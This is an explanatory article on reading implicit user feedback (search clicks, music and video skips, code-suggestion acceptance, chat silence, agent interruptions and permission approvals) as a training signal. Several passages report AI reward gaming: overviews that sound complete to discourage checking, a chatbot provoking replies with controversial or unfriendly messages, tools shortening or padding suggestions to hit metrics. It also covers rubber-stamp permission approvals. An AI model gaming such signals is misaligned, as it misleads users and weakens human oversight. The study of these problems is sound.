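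Across about 4,000 other experiments, the session success rate changed significantly about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user. This lets Microsoft run experiments on fewer users, but it doesn't necessarily make the measure correct more often. For example, a new layout can change how much people scroll without changing whether they find anything. Microsoft doesn't use the measure when a change interferes with the data required to calculate it, and still checks older measures alongside it.

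### Why AI overviews make clicks harder to read

AI overviews are generated summaries that search engines put above the ordinary results, so users often don't have to open a page. In Pew Research Center's browsing data from 2025, Google users in the United States ended their browsing session more often after a results page with an AI summary than after one without.

A browsing record shows that a session ended but not why, so it can't settle whether Google's summaries satisfied the users who left without clicking. Searches with and without summaries also differ, since Google doesn't show summaries at random. If it shows them mostly for simple questions, users might have left early anyway. A user can also leave satisfied with a summary that is wrong.

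*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (November 2026) includes users' own ratings of the overviews, which browsing records lack. It uses 6,589 logged queries from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine. A pop-up under the overview prompted them to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. As with thumbs ratings, the people who answered may not be typical.

In ordinary search, researchers usually count a visit of more than 30 seconds to a linked page as a good sign, because the user presumably found the page useful. When an overview appears above the results, a long visit can mean that the overview was inadequate. Suppose a traveller asks whether she needs a visa, and the overview doesn't cover her nationality. She opens an embassy's website and reads for three minutes to find the answer. Another user asks how high Everest is, gets the height from the overview, and then reads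 about the first ascent for three minutes out of curiosity. Both logs show a three-minute visit, but only the second user was happy with the overview.

To tell such cases apart, the paper's method gives a language model the query, the overview, the user's behaviour and the text of the pages she saw or opened. The model interprets each action as a sign of satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither, then predicts her rating. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for predicting the rating accurately and for interpreting the important actions as a larger model did. They kept the larger model's interpretations only from attempts in which it predicted the rating correctly.

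They tested the method on 1,318 queries held out of training, alongside methods from ordinary search and methods that judge only the overview. They also gave the ordinary search methods a score for the overview's quality.

| Method | Information used | Correlation with users' ratings | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for how relevant the overview is to the query | Query and overview | 0.32 | 1.49 |
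| Language model that reasons about likely satisfaction | Query and overview | 0.37 | 1.43 |
| Fixed rule based on clicks and reworded queries | Behaviour and quality score | 0.18 | 1.45 |
| Fixed rule based on time spent | Behaviour and quality score | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| Decision trees trained on users' ratings | Behaviour and quality score | 0.41 | 1.23 |
| The paper's method | Query, overview, behaviour and page text | 0.46 | 1.08 |

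The fixed rules from ordinary search did badly, and the rule based on clicks and reworded queries did worse than ignoring behaviour. Behaviour became useful once a model had learned from users' ratings or could read the text around each action. In a version without the special training, the correlation was 0.41 with all the information, 0.35 without behaviour and 0.36 without the overview's text. Behaviour therefore adds information that a reader can't get from the overview alone.

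The best predictions are still rough. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in users' ratings, and an average error of more than one point can make a satisfied user look indifferent. In half of the test cases, none of the model's interpretations matched any reason the user had ticked on the feedback form.

The researchers suggest using predicted satisfaction as a reward to train the system that writes the overviews. Errors in the predictions would then shape the overviews. If the model counts a quick departure as evidence that the overview was enough, the system could earn a higher reward by writing overviews that sound complete and give people no reason to check the sources.

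## What does skipping or dismissing a suggestion reveal?

Skipping a song is better evidence of what a user wants than not clicking a search result, because the listener has usually heard the start of the song, while the searcher may never have looked at the result. But a skip doesn't show why the listener skipped.

### Skips in music streaming

Brost, Mehrotra and Jehan (2019), in *The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset*, released logs of 160 million Spotify sessions. The logs distinguish three kinds of skip by whether the listener played the track very briefly, briefly or for most of its length. Someone who leaves a song near the end probably didn't dislike it, and *Leveraging Negative Signals with Self-Attention for Sequential Music Recommendation* (2023) counts only the first two kinds as negative. About 15% of the tracks in its sample were skipped. *Enhancing Sequential Music Recommendation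 with Negative Feedback-informed Contrastive Learning* (2024) reports about 50% in another sample of the same data.

Whether people skip depends heavily on what else they are doing. Brost and colleagues found that listeners were least likely to skip a track when the previous one had played to the end. They were more likely to skip tracks they had picked themselves, perhaps because they were paying more attention. Music Machinery's *The Skip* (2014) found that listeners skipped 51.1% of songs on phones and 40.1% on desktop computers, and concluded that people skip less when music is in the background.

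Meggetto (2024), in *The Users' Behaviour in Audio Streaming Services*, found four kinds of session in the Spotify data. In the first, people mostly listen; in the second, they mostly skip; in the third, they listen and then start skipping; and in the fourth, they skip until they settle down to listen. When Meggetto trained a model to predict skips, the listener's behaviour predicted them better than the song or the context did.

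A skip may also be a reaction to one moment in a song. In *The universality of skipping behaviours on music streaming platforms*, Donier (2020) reports that each song has a stable pattern of when people skip, which he attributes to their responses to a few events in it. For example, a listener who skips when a long drum solo starts may have enjoyed the song until then.

Suppose a listener likes 70 of 100 songs. When she is paying attention, she skips 80% of the songs she dislikes. She also skips 30% of the ones she likes, because they don't suit her mood. She skips 24 songs she dislikes and 21 she likes, so she likes 47% of the songs she skips. Of the 55 songs she lets play, she dislikes only 6, or 11%.

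When she is cooking, she skips only 20% of the songs she dislikes and 5% of the ones she likes. So she dislikes 27% of the songs she lets play, close to the 30% she dislikes overall. When she is paying attention, letting a song play is good evidence that she likes it, but when she is cooking, it is almost no evidence.

### Skips in short video

Short-video apps play each video automatically, so users may watch videos they never chose. Users rarely press like or dislike, and a skip is often the only reaction the company gets, according to *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (2023).

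In *Understanding and Modeling Passive-Negative Feedback for Short-video Sequential Recommendation*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested whether skips improve recommendations, using data from two Chinese services, Kuaishou and WeChat. They counted a video as liked if the user watched more than half of it, and as skipped if the user left within three seconds. The scores below measure how well each model ranks videos the user liked above others. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

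| Model | Kuaishou | WeChat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model that ignores skips | 0.583 | 0.645 |
| Same model, with skips as ordinary negative examples | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Pan and colleagues' model | 0.636 | 0.661 |

Pan and colleagues found that treating skips as dislikes made video recommendations worse. Skipped videos were more similar to liked ones than randomly chosen videos were, and often shared the same narrow category. They infer that a skipped video usually matches some of the user's interests but fails on one point. But the recommender chose both the liked and the skipped videos to suit the user, so they would be similar whatever the reason for skipping.

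Their model tries to identify which interest explains why a user chose one item and skipped another. Suppose she watches a quiet cat video and skips a loud one. Both score 0.9 for her interest in cats, so that interest can't explain her choice. For quietness, the first scores 0.7 and the second 0.1. The model picks the interest with the largest gap, here quietness, and adjusts the weight of her earlier choices according to whether they reflect it. But another model, which ignored skips, scored 0.611 on Kuaishou, so skips may explain less of the improvement than the table suggests.

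Google engineers had more success with a simpler method. *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (Wang, Halpern and colleagues, 2023) describes their test of it on a short-form content platform that serves billions of people. Their recommender gives each item a probability *p* of being the right one to recommend. For items the user reacted well to, training minimises −log *p*, which pushes *p* up. For items the user disliked or skipped, they added a term, −log(1 − *p*), which pushes *p* down.

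The loss for a skip, −log(1 − *p*), has a slope of about 1 when *p* is small. Treating a skip as a negative like would instead mean minimising log *p*, whose slope is 1/*p*. In a huge catalogue *p* may be one in a million, so that slope would be a million and a single skip could disrupt the training.

Training on skips raised a measure of overall enjoyment by 0.40% and the diversity of recommendations by 0.88%, and cut repeated skips of the same creator by 1.44%. In the same feed, training on dislikes cut repeated dislikes of the same creator by 7.10%. The larger drop fits with a dislike being a clearer sign than a skip that a user doesn't want an item, although people also skip for many reasons that a recommender can't change. The effects are small, but the training changed only an early stage of the system, and later stages already filtered out some unwanted items.

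These results seem to conflict with those of Pan and colleagues. Both teams adjusted how much skips counted, so careful weighting alone doesn't explain the difference. But Pan and colleagues tested how well models predicted behaviour in old logs, while Google tested how people responded to new recommendations, which is closer to what a developer wants to know.

A more recent approach predicts why a user dislikes something. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail*, labelled users' reasons for disliking videos and trained a system of AI agents to infer them from the video and the user's history. When they deployed it on a business platform, average watch time rose 6.2% and the rate of fast skips fell 9.4%.

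### Accepting and rejecting code

Code completion tools make suggestions while people are typing. GitHub Copilot shows its suggestion in grey text when the programmer pauses, and she can press Tab to accept it. Copilot logs a rejection if she presses Escape or types something different. Pressing Escape is a deliberate dismissal, but a programmer who keeps typing may not have read the suggestion.

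In *Reading Between the Lines: Modeling User Behavior and Costs in AI-Assisted Programming*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) gave 21 programmers short coding tasks. Immediately afterwards, the programmers watched a recording of their screen and labelled what they had been doing at each point. They had accepted 34% of 1,024 suggestions, but the rate varied greatly with the activity.

| Activity | Accepted, if she was doing this while the suggestion was on screen | Accepted, if she was doing this just before it appeared |
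|---|---|---|
| Checking a suggestion | 80% | 56% |
| Waiting for a suggestion | 10% | 58% |
| Thinking about what to write | 12% | 27% |
| Writing new code | 7% | 31% |
| Writing a prompt for Copilot | 11% | 22% |

The middle column exaggerates the effect of the activity, because someone who is writing new code while a suggestion is on screen has usually rejected it already by typing. In the last column, which avoids most of this problem, programmers who were waiting for a suggestion accepted it almost twice as often as those who had been writing code. Better suggestions may explain some of that gap, since people probably wait when they expect a good one.

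Acceptance can be misleading too. Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before checking it properly, either to see it with normal code colouring or to see what Copilot would add next. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of the ones they had checked first. They spent an average of about 3 seconds checking the unchecked suggestions before accepting them, but 15 seconds including later checks. In a log that records only the Tab key, all of these acceptances would look like approval.

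Programmers prompt Copilot by writing comments in their code, and it often interrupts with suggestions before they finish. They accepted only 10.7% of 234 such suggestions, but 81.3% of their 59 attempts at prompting ended with an accepted suggestion. They wanted Copilot's help, but only once they had finished writing the prompt.

The early suggestions may also have been worse, because Copilot was working from an unfinished or unclear request. One programmer wanted the position of the largest value in a table, but Copilot suggested code that returned the value itself. She reworded the comment that had prompted it and accepted the next suggestion. She was right to reject the first one, though the wording of her comment was partly to blame for it.

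### When a suggestion is worth showing

Even a good suggestion takes time to read. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) works out how likely a programmer must be to accept a suggestion for showing it to save time. In a simplified version, let *V* be the time she spends checking the suggestion, *W* the time she would need to write the code herself, *E* the time she spends editing the suggestion if she accepts it, and *p* the probability that she accepts.

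1. If the tool shows nothing, she spends *W*.
2. If it shows the suggestion, she spends *V* on checking, then *E* with probability *p* or *W* with probability 1 − *p*. The average is *V* + *pE* + (1 − *p*)*W*.
3. Showing it saves time if the second amount is smaller than the first, which means that *p*(*W* − *E*) must be greater than *V*.

The tool should therefore show the suggestion only if:

*p* > *V* / (*W* − *E*)

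If checking takes 3 seconds, writing the code takes 20 and editing takes 5, the threshold is 3/15, or 20%. If she also waits a second for the suggestion, that second is added to the checking time and the threshold rises to 4/15, or 27%.

The formula assumes that a rejected suggestion is useless. But a programmer might reject the code and still learn from it which function she needs. If that saves her 2 seconds on average, the threshold falls from 20% to about 8%. Mozannar and colleagues recognise that rejected suggestions can be useful, but their method doesn't account for this.

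The time programmers spend checking suggestions is also hard to predict, and the researchers' best model explained only 13% of the variation. They therefore focused on predicting acceptance, using logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft who had accepted about a fifth of 168,807 suggestions. In their test data the acceptance rate was 22.5%. They calculated that a filter could have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions, and that programmers would have rejected 91.3% of the hidden ones.

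They estimate that the filter would have raised the acceptance rate to 45.6%, though they expect this is too high. Their percentages imply about 38%. Out of 1,000 suggestions, programmers accept 225. The filter would have hidden 529, including 46 that programmers would have accepted, leaving 179 accepted out of 471 shown. The acceptance rate would have risen by more than two thirds, but programmers would have accepted about a fifth fewer suggestions.

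Whether the filter helps depends on how long users take to check a suggestion. With the times in the example above, hiding the 483 unwanted suggestions saves 3 seconds each, or about 24 minutes. Hiding the 46 wanted ones loses 12 seconds each, or about 9 minutes. If checking took only half a second, the filter would save about 4 minutes and lose about 11. The acceptance rate would rise by the same amount in both cases.

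### Cursor's training of Tab

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its suggestion model, Tab, directly on acceptances and rejections. Tab predicts the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they trained it to make no suggestion when it has nothing useful to offer. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported that Cursor released the new model that September.

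They explain the method with a simplified set of rewards:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The programmer accepts the suggestion | 0.75 |
| The programmer rejects the suggestion | −0.25 |
| Tab shows nothing | 0 |

If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which equals *p* − 0.25. Tab therefore does better by showing nothing when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. For example, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.15 at a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 at 10%.

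With any reward *R* for acceptance and penalty *C* for rejection, showing a suggestion pays if:

*p* > *C* / (*R* + *C*)

This gives the same answer as the calculation with times. In that example, an accepted suggestion saves 12 seconds and a rejected one wastes 3, so the threshold is 3/(12 + 3), or 20%. Equal rewards and penalties would make the threshold 50%. A developer who chooses these numbers is deciding how many unwanted interruptions to tolerate for each useful suggestion, which is three at Cursor's example threshold.

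The penalty doesn't depend on why the programmer rejected the suggestion. If she was busy, the suggestion still interrupted her, so it makes sense to discourage similar interruptions. But the penalty also makes Tab less likely to produce that code in similar situations, even if the code was right and only the timing was bad.

Cursor used a policy gradient method, a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model makes its choices partly at random. The method works only on data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to put each new version into the editor and collect users' reactions to it. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

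Tab gets a reward of zero when it withholds a suggestion, whether or not the programmer would have accepted it. If Tab stopped making some kind of suggestion, it would therefore get no more evidence about that kind, just as a search engine gets no feedback on results it never displays. The randomness protects against this only if Tab still makes such suggestions occasionally.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while seeing far fewer that they didn't want. Mozannar and colleagues' filter would have done worse, because it also hid many useful suggestions. But the accepted suggestions could have become shorter or easier, which wouldn't be visible in the two published percentages. Cursor's actual reward depends on the suggestion's size,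 which should make this less likely.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source project that follows Cursor's approach and records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. Programmers in Mozannar and colleagues' user study took about 6 seconds on average to accept or reject a suggestion, but the times varied widely. A 10-second limit would probably count some careful readers as rejecting code they were about to accept.

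### Why GitHub also measures retained text

A tool can raise its acceptance rate by making shorter suggestions. Suppose it has a five-line suggestion and each line has an independent 90% chance of being right. All five lines are right 59% of the time, but the first line is right 90% of the time. A tool tuned to maximize its acceptance rate would offer only the first line, even if the programmer would rather have all five.

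Mozannar and colleagues tested this in their 2023 paper by training a model on Copilot's logs to predict acceptance. They took 164 programming problems with known solutions and used the model to estimate which portion of each solution, counting from the start, programmers were most likely to accept. The best choice would usually be the whole solution, since all of it was correct. Given the problem description and at least one line of the solution, the model gave its highest score to a portion within the first fifth of the remaining code in over 60 problems. In at least 40, the top-scoring portion was only the first token, which is a word or part of a word. The model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot showed, so Copilot's behavior may explain part of this result.

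According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many characters of suggested text programmers accept and keep.

Suppose one tool makes 100 suggestions of 10 characters each, and programmers accept half of them and keep all of the accepted text. Another makes 100 suggestions of 80 characters each, and programmers accept a quarter of them and keep 60% of the accepted text. The first tool has twice the acceptance rate, but it contributes 500 characters to the finished code, compared with 1,200 for the second. Counting retained text also corrects for programmers who accept first and check later, if they delete the bad code before the count.

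A target based on the amount of text would create a different problem, because a tool could meet it by adding harmless but useless text. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning produced completions that were too long and full of comments, so the company had to penalize unnecessary comments. Programmers may also keep bad code because they haven't noticed what is wrong with it.

For a related feature that predicts a programmer's next edit, GitHub tracks how often people accept a suggestion and how often they actively hide one. It compared each new release with the version then in use. The last column multiplies the change in the number of suggestions shown by the change in the acceptance rate, assuming both are relative.

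| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | No change |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The acceptance rate rose most in November, when programmers probably accepted slightly fewer suggestions than before, and least in April, when they accepted far more. GitHub made the May release suggest code less often because developers had complained of too many suggestions, so they may have valued fewer interruptions more than extra code. Other developers asked for a more assertive tool. GitHub is exploring a version that adapts to whether each person accepts, dismisses or ignores its suggestions.

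When a programmer types over a suggestion, the log also contains what she wrote in its place. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) propose treating a user's edited text as better than the model's text, without assuming that it is perfect. In their tests on sentiment, summarisation and assistant tasks, models learned faster from such improvements than from ordinary comparisons between two of their own answers. The method is better suited to a programmer who corrects a suggested line than to one who ignores it, because the line she writes after ignoring a suggestion may have a different purpose and doesn't show what was wrong with the suggestion.

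## What does silence mean in a conversation?

Someone who reads a chat assistant's answer often leaves nothing in the log, whereas a programmer who types over a suggestion leaves her own version. A search user who dislikes one result can click another, but an assistant normally gives a single answer, so its user has no alternative to choose. It is also harder to define what counts as seeing the answer, since the user may have read only the first 200 of its 600 words.

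Suppose 70% of users would find any given passage useful, and that 90% read the start of an answer but only 30% reach the end. If the passages are code, and users copy 90% of the useful code they read, an uncopied passage has a 31% chance of being useful to the user if it is at the start and a 63% chance if it is at the end. If the passages are advice, and users copy only 20% of the useful advice they read, the chances are 66% and 69%. How far people read therefore greatly affects how likely an uncopied passage is to be useful when users copy most of what they find useful, but has little effect when they rarely copy it.

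### How much of an answer people read

Chang and colleagues also recorded mouse movements in their webcam study. Their 59 crowd workers completed 1,336 question-answering tasks on Wikipedia topics chosen to be familiar in name only. In about half the tasks, two models answered side by side and the worker picked the better answer. In the rest, the worker rated one answer at a time.

Workers looked mostly at the early part of an answer. They read short answers quickly and reread them, but spent more of their time near the beginning of long ones. Layout also affected where they looked. When two answers appeared side by side, workers concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand one, but looked more at the next few lines of the left-hand one, which they also read faster. An estimate of reading depth for one design therefore may not hold for another.

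In long answers, the position of the mouse closely matched where workers were looking, because they had to move it over the text to scroll. In short answers, the match was weak. A company without access to webcams could therefore use mouse movements to estimate how far someone read a long answer, but they would be much less informative for a short answer that fits on the screen.

The researchers then tried to predict which of two answers a worker preferred. Models that saw only the question and the answers were right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that also used reading behaviour was right 64% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 63% without the webcam data and 61% without the mouse data. Workers tended to prefer answers they had read further into and spent longer on.

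The 64% accuracy may be slightly too high because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61%. Prediction was much harder when workers saw only one answer, which is what most assistants show. Reading behaviour and text together explained only about 5% of the variation in workers' ratings from 1 to 5.

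Reading time is also ambiguous. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), an eye-tracking study of 24 people reading model responses, found that people spend longer on longer words. The time a user spends on an answer therefore depends partly on its wording, whether or not she likes it.

Chang and colleagues' workers were paid and had to judge each answer before asking the next question, so they probably read more carefully than ordinary users. The researchers also removed 24 workers after checks that included how much of the answers they had looked at. This made the data cleaner, but it may have removed the workers most like users who ignore answers.

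### What the next message shows

If the user writes again, her message may explain what was wrong. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studies feedback in two large collections of conversations: WildChat, from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs, and LMSYS, from a website where people compare models. The paper counts a message as feedback if the user praises the answer, rewords her request, points out a mistake or asks for something that was missing.

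By this definition, more than half of users' messages later in a conversation contained feedback, most of it negative. Nam and colleagues had found a positive or negative mood in only about 8% of turns with Google's coding assistant, but people can ask for a correction without sounding annoyed.

Praise was rare and sometimes misleading. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read some of these requests and found users praising the model for complying when it should have refused. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would also reward some answers the model should not have given.

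When a user's next message contains no complaint, that is mild evidence that the answer was good. Suppose users like 70% of answers and complain about 40% of the ones they dislike. If a user writes again without complaining, the chance that she liked the answer rises from 70% to about 80%. But the developer has to recognise complaints, and the model that Liu and colleagues used to find feedback caught only 36% of it in fully labelled conversations. With a detector that misses that many complaints, the chance rises to about 73%, even if the detector never raises a false alarm.

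Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints. They gave it the complaint in one version and only the request in the other. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers. The table gives the results for WildChat, as scored by GPT-4.

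| Training data | Vicuna, short questions | Mistral, short questions | Vicuna, complex questions | Mistral, complex questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints, written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers to the same requests, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

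Using the complaints gave the best scores on short questions, but on complex ones it did much worse than ignoring the complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on the requests that had gone wrong may help only with easy tasks, or that the complaints may teach a model to guess what people leave unsaid, which is harmful when the instructions are already complete.

The second explanation fits the table better. The last two rows use the same requests, so the requests can't explain the large gap between them on complex questions. If a user asks for a chart and then complains that the vertical axis has no label, the new answer will include a label she hadn't asked for. A model trained on thousands of such answers may start adding things to requests that already specify everything.

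Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (September 2026) blame the way researchers score the answers. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, they planted errors in good answers, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. They then asked two models to improve the answers, with and without feedback that explained the error. The larger model fixed 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with it, while the smaller one fixed 43% without and 78% with. When the feedback came from complaints in 1,000 real conversations, the larger model's success rate rose from 70% to 89% and the smaller one's from 26% to 53%.

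Even vague feedback helped in a smaller test. The smaller model fixed 49% of the errors without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. So a user who says only that an answer is wrong still gives the developer information that silence doesn't.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem. A model judging the answers should have preferred that one every time. In the real conversations, it did so in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The researchers suggest that models have trouble recognising errors they can't fix themselves, so user feedback gives them information they lack. On planted errors, the larger model judged correctly 88% of the time when it could fix the error alone and 72% of the time when it had needed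 feedback. This gap supports their explanation, though 72% is too high to conclude that models can't detect these errors at all.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker. Another model judged whether each answer had dealt with the complaint, and its agreement with human checkers was poor (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). An answer written to satisfy a complaint is also bound to do well on a test of whether it satisfies that complaint. A biased judge doesn't easily explain Liu and colleagues' results, since GPT-4 scored both sets of questions and gave higher scores to training with complaints on the short ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, so it's possible that complaints help fix individual answers but are bad training data for complex requests.

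Some complaints shouldn't change how the model responds to everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to pick out complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question, and fewer than half of the complaints did. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it has to be vegan, the assistant should remember that for her, but it shouldn't assume that everyone who asks for pasta wants a vegan recipe.

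### When the user doesn't write again

One early approach treated the end of a conversation as a sign of failure. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, Meta's social chatbot. They labelled each message good if the user replied and bad if the user left, then trained a model to predict the label. BlenderBot wrote 20 candidate messages at a time, and the model chose the one most likely to get a reply. The researchers also tried favouring messages likely to get long or joyful replies.

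| Reply the model aimed for | People preferred the new message | People preferred the original | Controversial messages | Unfriendly messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BlenderBot) | – | – | 17% | 9% |
| Any reply | 32% | 33% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | 43% | 31% | 17% | 12.5% |
| Joyful, at least 5 words | 36.5% | 27% | 8.5% | 6% |

Optimizing the chatbot to get any reply did not improve its messages, and it made more of them controversial or unfriendly. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking people into answering. Optimizing for long replies produced messages that people preferred, but more of those were unfriendly too. Only the versions that also considered the mood of the reply reduced both controversial and unfriendly messages.

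With a practical assistant, there is even less reason to treat a reply as approval. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) found that users became less satisfied as coding conversations got longer. In long conversations, the first answers had usually missed what the user needed, and more of the later messages were about fixing errors. Bug fixing was the main task in 71.4% of conversations with 14 turns.

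Leaving a conversation can suggest satisfaction in one product and dissatisfaction in another. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with an answer. With a practical question, perhaps 80% of satisfied users leave straight away, but only 40% of dissatisfied users do, because the rest try again. If a user leaves, the chance that she was satisfied rises from 60% to 75%. With a social chatbot, perhaps 20% of satisfied users leave after a given message, compared with 60% of dissatisfied users. If a user leaves, the chance that she was satisfied then falls to 33%.

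OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. This is a sensible goal, and it is consistent with what search researchers call good abandonment. The statement doesn't explain how OpenAI distinguishes a user who finished from one who gave up, though it does say that the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits may separate the two groups over time, but they are as imperfect a measure here as in search.

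It is hard to tell from a transcript whether the user finished their task. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two people judged whether the user's main task was complete by the end of each conversation. They agreed on only 62% of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.25. A language model matched their judgements no better than they matched each other's. Many of the conversations the model labelled incomplete had no real task, such as those where the user only said "Hi".

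A user may also have several aims in one conversation. *ShareChat* (2025) used a language model to list users' intentions in each conversation and judge whether the assistant had fulfilled each one completely, partly or not at all. Conversations with ChatGPT or Claude typically contained two intentions, while those with Gemini, Grok or Perplexity typically contained one. If the woman with the dense sourdough had also asked how to store her starter, she might have left with one good answer and one bad one. Neither study could check its labels against what the users thought.

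### When nobody interrupts an agent

Agents are AI systems that use tools to do things such as edit files or run commands. While an agent is working, silence means that the user hasn't stopped it. She may be watching and happy with what she sees, or she may be reading her email.

Many users watch an agent some of the time and do other things the rest. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one described stopping a run because the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But eleven said they switched to other work while they waited, and seven said they used their phones or social media. Even when people watched, they often couldn't follow the agent's record of what it was doing. One participant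 with no technical background said, "I basically trust it." When someone like that doesn't interrupt, we learn little about whether the agent is doing the right thing.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest set of figures, from its coding agent, Claude Code. In about 20% of sessions, new users let the agent run without approving each action, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

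Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions is good evidence that experienced users haven't just stopped paying attention, though Anthropic recognises that they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The figures don't show whether anyone was watching during the 91% of turns without an interruption. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so many end before the user has time to object.

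An interruption isn't always a complaint. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing information (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). But 7% of the time they already had enough help to continue alone, and another 7% of the time they wanted to do the next step themselves. A developer who penalised the agent for every interruption would therefore sometimes penalise it for helping.

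Users often object only after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after another 45.7%. If a developer counted every uninterrupted turn as a success, nearly half of those labels would conflict with what the user wrote next.

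Keeping the agent's code isn't clear approval either. Programmers committed (saved to the project's history) 65% of the agent's code when it wrote virtually everything, and 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. The agent may have done better work when it wrote virtually everything, but Baumann and colleagues point out that users may also have checked it less. The code from those sessions introduced about three times as many security flaws per line, which fits with less checking but could also mean that people gave the agent riskier jobs.

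When an agent asks for permission, the user has to respond, so her answer ought to mean more than silence. But people get used to clicking "approve", which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to perform an action but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most of the actions are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading. Still, the difference suggests that approving a plan is stronger evidence of agreement than approving a single command.

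To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after answering 50 or more requests.

With refusal rates like these, an approval gives almost no information about whether a command is safe. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous and that users approve 98% of the safe ones. If they also approve 86.4% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, about 0.9% of the approved commands are dangerous, compared with 1% of all commands. After 50 requests, an approval makes even less difference.

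The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people working on their own projects and may have been less careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. In those sessions the user makes fewer decisions that a log can record, so more of the evidence about what she wants must come from what she writes afterwards.

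## Can a reward model be trained when most responses get no reaction?

Researchers studying how people train virtual animals and robots had to interpret silence years before chat assistants became common. In their experiments, a person watches a program act and can reward or punish it, but often does neither. Some early programs skipped those moments, and others counted them as zero reward. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that uses a trainer's habits to infer what her silence means.

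### Learning a trainer's habits

Volunteers in the study taught an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. Every two seconds a rat appeared from one of 12 places around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The volunteer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

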